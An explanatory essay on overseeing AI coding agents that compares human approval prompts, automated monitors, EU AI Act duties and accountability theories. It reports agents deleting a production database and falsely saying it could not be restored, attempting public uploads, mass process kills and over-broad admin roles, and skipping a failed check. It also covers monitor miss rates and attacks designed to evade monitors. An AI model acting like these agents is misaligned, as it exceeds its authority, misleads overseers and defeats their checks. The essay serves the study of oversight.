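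Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating development data from live data automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. For mistakes made during development, this separation is better than either an approval prompt or a monitor, because only test data is at risk and neither a person nor a monitor has to judge the command.

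The damage was smaller than it first appeared. The agent had told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Masad said that backups existed and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack suggested that the affair was largely a social media storm and that Lemkin should have checked the manual. Heise online reported that Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work.

The agent's false statement is another reason for an approval prompt to take its facts from separate software, here the database or the backup system, rather than from the agent. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves similar caution, because a model can give a plausible reason for an action even when that reason didn't cause it.

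### Three actions that Anthropic's monitor stopped

Successful blocks seldom become public. Anthropic's article announcing auto mode as the default describes three blocks that auto mode's monitor made inside the company. Anthropic chose the examples, and no outside investigator has examined them the way regulators examined Citigroup's error.

In the first incident, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked that attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

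The second incident happened late in a long session on a computing cluster. Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods, small groups of programs that run together. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

In the third incident, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account, and the monitor detected the mismatch.

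Blocking the role was clearly right, because the user had already asked for read-only access and a narrower role would provide it. Choosing that role would take the agent one more attempt. Asking the user to approve the broader role would have added a chance of error, especially if the prompt showed only the role's technical name.

The case of the report is less clear-cut. The monitor was right to stop the agent from publishing it, but the agent then needed somewhere else to put it, and the user could easily say where. Blocking first also changed the question from whether to approve the upload to where to put the report, which the user couldn't answer with an absent-minded "yes".

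In the cluster incident, the right choice depends on what the user had asked for, which Anthropic doesn't say. If the user wanted to clear the whole cluster, blocking the commands would have briefly delayed legitimate work. But ending the training jobs by mistake could have wasted far more time, so it made sense to block the commands first and let the agent ask afterwards.

An agent can also override a soft stop, much as Citigroup's trader did. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode is designed to block the second attempt. An organisation without such a monitor could remove the option from the agent's permissions, so that only a person could use it.

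The three successes don't show how many harmless actions the monitor blocked in the same period, or how many harmful ones it allowed. Anthropic also doesn't report how its employees would have answered ordinary prompts, and some might have refused all three actions. A record of every serious block over a fixed period would be more useful evidence, if it included what the user decided next and an independent judgment of whether each block was right.

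## Legal duties and the case for keeping a person in the decision

Even if a monitor stops more harmful actions than a person would, there may be reasons to keep a person in the decision. The law may require it, and many people think a human should answer for what an agent does. Some also worry that a monitor will repeat the agent's mistakes, or that people who stop reviewing an agent's actions will forget how to do it.

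### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that the Act's Annex III covers. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that cleans up a developer's code branches probably wouldn't.

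These rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context. It explicitly requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Because Article 14 includes this requirement only for that case, the Act probably doesn't require a person to approve every action of other high-risk systems.

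### Whether an approval prompt complies

Article 14 also lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An approval prompt covers only part of the list.

| Overseers must be able to | What an approval prompt contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Shows one action at a time, so a harmful pattern is easy to miss |
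| Stay aware that they may rely too much on the system | Nothing by itself, and frequent prompts can make approval a habit |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | Helps if it explains what the action will do |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Lets them refuse an action, but not reverse one that has run |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | Holds up one action, after which the agent may try another way |

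*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 of the EU AI Act but defeats its purpose, while requiring approval before high-risk actions implements the article directly. Reviewing every action may not satisfy even the letter, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that this takes more than a person's presence in the process. If an organisation's reviewers approved most of the harmful actions planted to test them, it would be hard to call their oversight effective. The question isn't settled, because regulators are still working out how the Act applies to agents. A draft European standard, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies as prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn the oversight rules into technical requirements.

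The requirement about over-reliance, or automation bias, is probably the weakest part of the list, because people can know about the bias and still have it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act puts this duty on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn about approval fatigue, but the deployer decides how many prompts each employee must answer.

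Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether deployers must carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. However, Article 26 protects a deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that legislators expected deployers to carry out those measures.

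### Green's objection to oversight rules

Some critics think that rules like these can do harm. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this.
3. The policies therefore give little protection.
4. They still make the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt flawed systems, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

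Human review is also becoming the default safeguard in US proposals for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

The second step is too general to apply to every prompt. In the experiments with agents, people stopped between 14% and 76% of harmful actions, and Firefox users turned back from about 93% of malware warnings. People's ability to oversee therefore depends on the task, and an organisation can measure it by testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Planted prompts would reveal that nobody reads an approval prompt, a failure that a checklist would miss.

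This reply narrows Green's argument but doesn't defeat it, because Green also wants evidence. Green's alternative, institutional oversight, requires an agency to first justify using the algorithm and show empirical support for the human oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives must then review and approve that justification. A democratic vote would be excessive for a company's coding agent, but the requirement for evidence is easy to apply there too.

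It should also apply to monitors. An organisation that replaces an untested reviewer with an untested monitor still has a false sense of security. Auto mode's 81% miss rate on deliberately unclear requests shows how far a monitor's performance on one kind of work can differ from its published average.

### Who answers for an approved action

Another argument for approval prompts is that somebody should answer for the harm an agent does, and since a monitor can't, a person should approve each action and answer for the result.

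*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to accept the first two claims and reject the conclusion. It argues that a person who puts an agent to work is answerable for harm within their role because they could have taken precautions earlier. That person chose the agent's task and limits, and could inspect its work and revise those limits. They remain answerable even if they did not approve any individual action and could not have foreseen the particular harm.

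Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people affected, which is different from deserving blame. Suppose a research leader's agent declines a student's requests for supervision. The leader might justify this by showing that other commitments were more urgent, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the gap in the agent's instructions. The leader deserves blame only if neither answer succeeds.

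This distinction helps in judging whether it is fair to hold approvers responsible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. A developer who sees "python3 setup.py" as the sixtieth prompt of the day meets the first condition because they have a "refuse" button, but may not meet the second or third. It is reasonable to ask that developer what happened, but unfair to put all the blame on them.

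Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that human review shifts the burden from technology companies to reviewers with little power. Baum and colleagues offer a way to resist this, because in their view one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If a permission system fails to enforce reasonable limits, its provider and its user can both be fully answerable for the harm. UK regulators took a similar approach when they fined Citigroup for weak controls after a mistaken share sale, even though a trader had overridden the warnings.

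The theory doesn't settle who should pay compensation. It covers only one person supervising agents, and would need more work before it applied to a company where several people share that role. But it shows that someone can still be responsible for a harm after an approval prompt is removed.

### Whether a person adds an independent view

A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Claude Code's monitor is also a Claude model, so a gap in training that leads the agent to take a dangerous action could also lead the monitor to allow it. The argument for asking a person is that they will make different mistakes than the models do.

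The published error rates already reflect some of the blind spots that the agent and the monitor plausibly share. For example, the monitor allowed 17% of the real overreaching actions that agents attempted, and in each of those cases both models were wrong.

The claim about people has less support. Anthropic's testers did even worse on the dangerous commands the monitor missed than on those it blocked. A person is more likely to help by knowing a fact the monitor lacks, such as which branches the request was about.

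Organisations can also get independence in other ways. They can run an agent in a sandbox, which limits it without relying on any model's judgment, use a monitor from a different developer, or have outside testers look for weaknesses. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to defeat the monitor, so the figures don't predict its miss rate in ordinary work.

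Outside testing also helps with a conflict of interest. A company that sells an agent benefits when the agent stops less often, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests with it. Individual users can't check a company's safety claims by answering prompts, because they don't know which harmful actions the monitor has allowed.

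### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails, and called this an "irony of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, arguing that extended use weakens the judgment and expertise people need to oversee them.

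This is more a reason against having people approve every action than for it, because clicking "allow" dozens of times a day gives a developer little practice in working out what a script does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, learn what kinds of error to expect, and rotate between tasks. An organisation could use a small part of the time that automated review saves for practice with planted mistakes and feedback. This would probably preserve more skill than keeping the approval prompts.

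It is uncertain how quickly reviewers lose their skills. Much of the evidence is about other uses of AI. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether developers become worse at recognising a dangerous command.

Careless approvals could also affect later agents. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is. If they are right, a careless approval can be worse than none, because the developer may count it as evidence that the action was good. Developers could reduce the risk by comparing approvals with an independent measure of how carefully people reviewed the plans.

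Mitchell and colleagues don't want more prompts, despite the title of their paper. They criticise companies for designing agents around speed and accuracy and leaving users to work out how to supervise them. They propose automating checks that don't need human judgment, reviewing related actions in batches, and asking harder questions, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", when the stakes are high. They also suggest that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval. That would be difficult for a coding agent, because the developer who wants the task finished is also the person who knows what the request meant. A company could let the developer answer questions about intent and have a colleague review the danger.

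### Why developers still recommend some manual review

The developers of coding agents argue that people approve prompts by habit or turn them off, while a monitor checks the last action of a session as closely as the first. Some of their security tests support this less than they seem to. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the monitor.

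Automated review may have made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that drop may have come from the sandbox, which full access removes.

Anthropic found that testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers use) themselves. The advice is consistent with the finding because the potential losses are different. In the earlier example of an urgent software release, harm would mean a loss of 100,000 minutes and a mistaken block a loss of 500. If the probability of harm is 0.5%, blocking has an expected loss of about 498 minutes, compared with about 66 for asking a careful reviewer and about 448 for asking one as inattentive as the testers.

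Anthropic's advice can therefore be right even when reviewers are poor, but most of its benefit depends on careful review. Anthropic hasn't published evidence that people catch more when they review production changes. An organisation that follows the advice should make those reviews rare, give people time for them, and test whether they work.

### Human roles beyond approving each action

People can control an agent without approving each action. Baum and colleagues draw on studies of automated machinery that divide a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. With approval prompts, people do the monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is the hardest part to do well for long, while planning, teaching and learning happen mostly before or after the agent works.

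Before the agent starts, a person can set its purpose, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh, and when it must ask. Baum and colleagues argue that this approach, combined with later inspection, is compatible with Article 14. The main difficulty is that people can't foresee every case, so they have to revise the limits as they see what the agent does. Baum and colleagues also warn that written limits and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre" if they don't change how the agent behaves.

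People can also approve a plan, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But a plan controls the agent only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A monitor could make that assumption safer by comparing each action with the approved plan and blocking any departure or asking a person about it.

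Some harms are visible only when someone looks at many actions together. The research leader's agent might decline each of a student's requests for a good reason and still leave the student without supervision for weeks. A person approving the refusals one by one could easily miss this, but would probably notice it when reading a month of them at once.

Checking everything afterwards also has problems. Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

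A small random sample isn't enough to find rare harm either. With the base rate and monitor from the earlier example, a random sample of 200 allowed actions would have only about a 3% chance of including a harmful one. Auditors should therefore review more of the irreversible actions and the cases where the monitor was unsure, and use random samples mainly to look for patterns and estimate error rates.

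The deletion of Summer Yue's emails showed that someone also needs to be able to stop an agent without relying on its cooperation. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to.

Many researchers, developers and governments now favour graded oversight, which combines these roles and varies the amount of human involvement with the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a range of oversight, from auditing an action afterwards to approving it in advance, depending on the action's risk. In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's government asks organisations to define points that require human approval. The triggers it gives are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

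Some versions also relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Audits are better evidence of reliability than a long run of approvals, but they need to be large. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below one in 1,000, provided they would have recognised any harm. The organisation would have to repeat much of that work when the developer replaced the model or the agent started a different kind of task.
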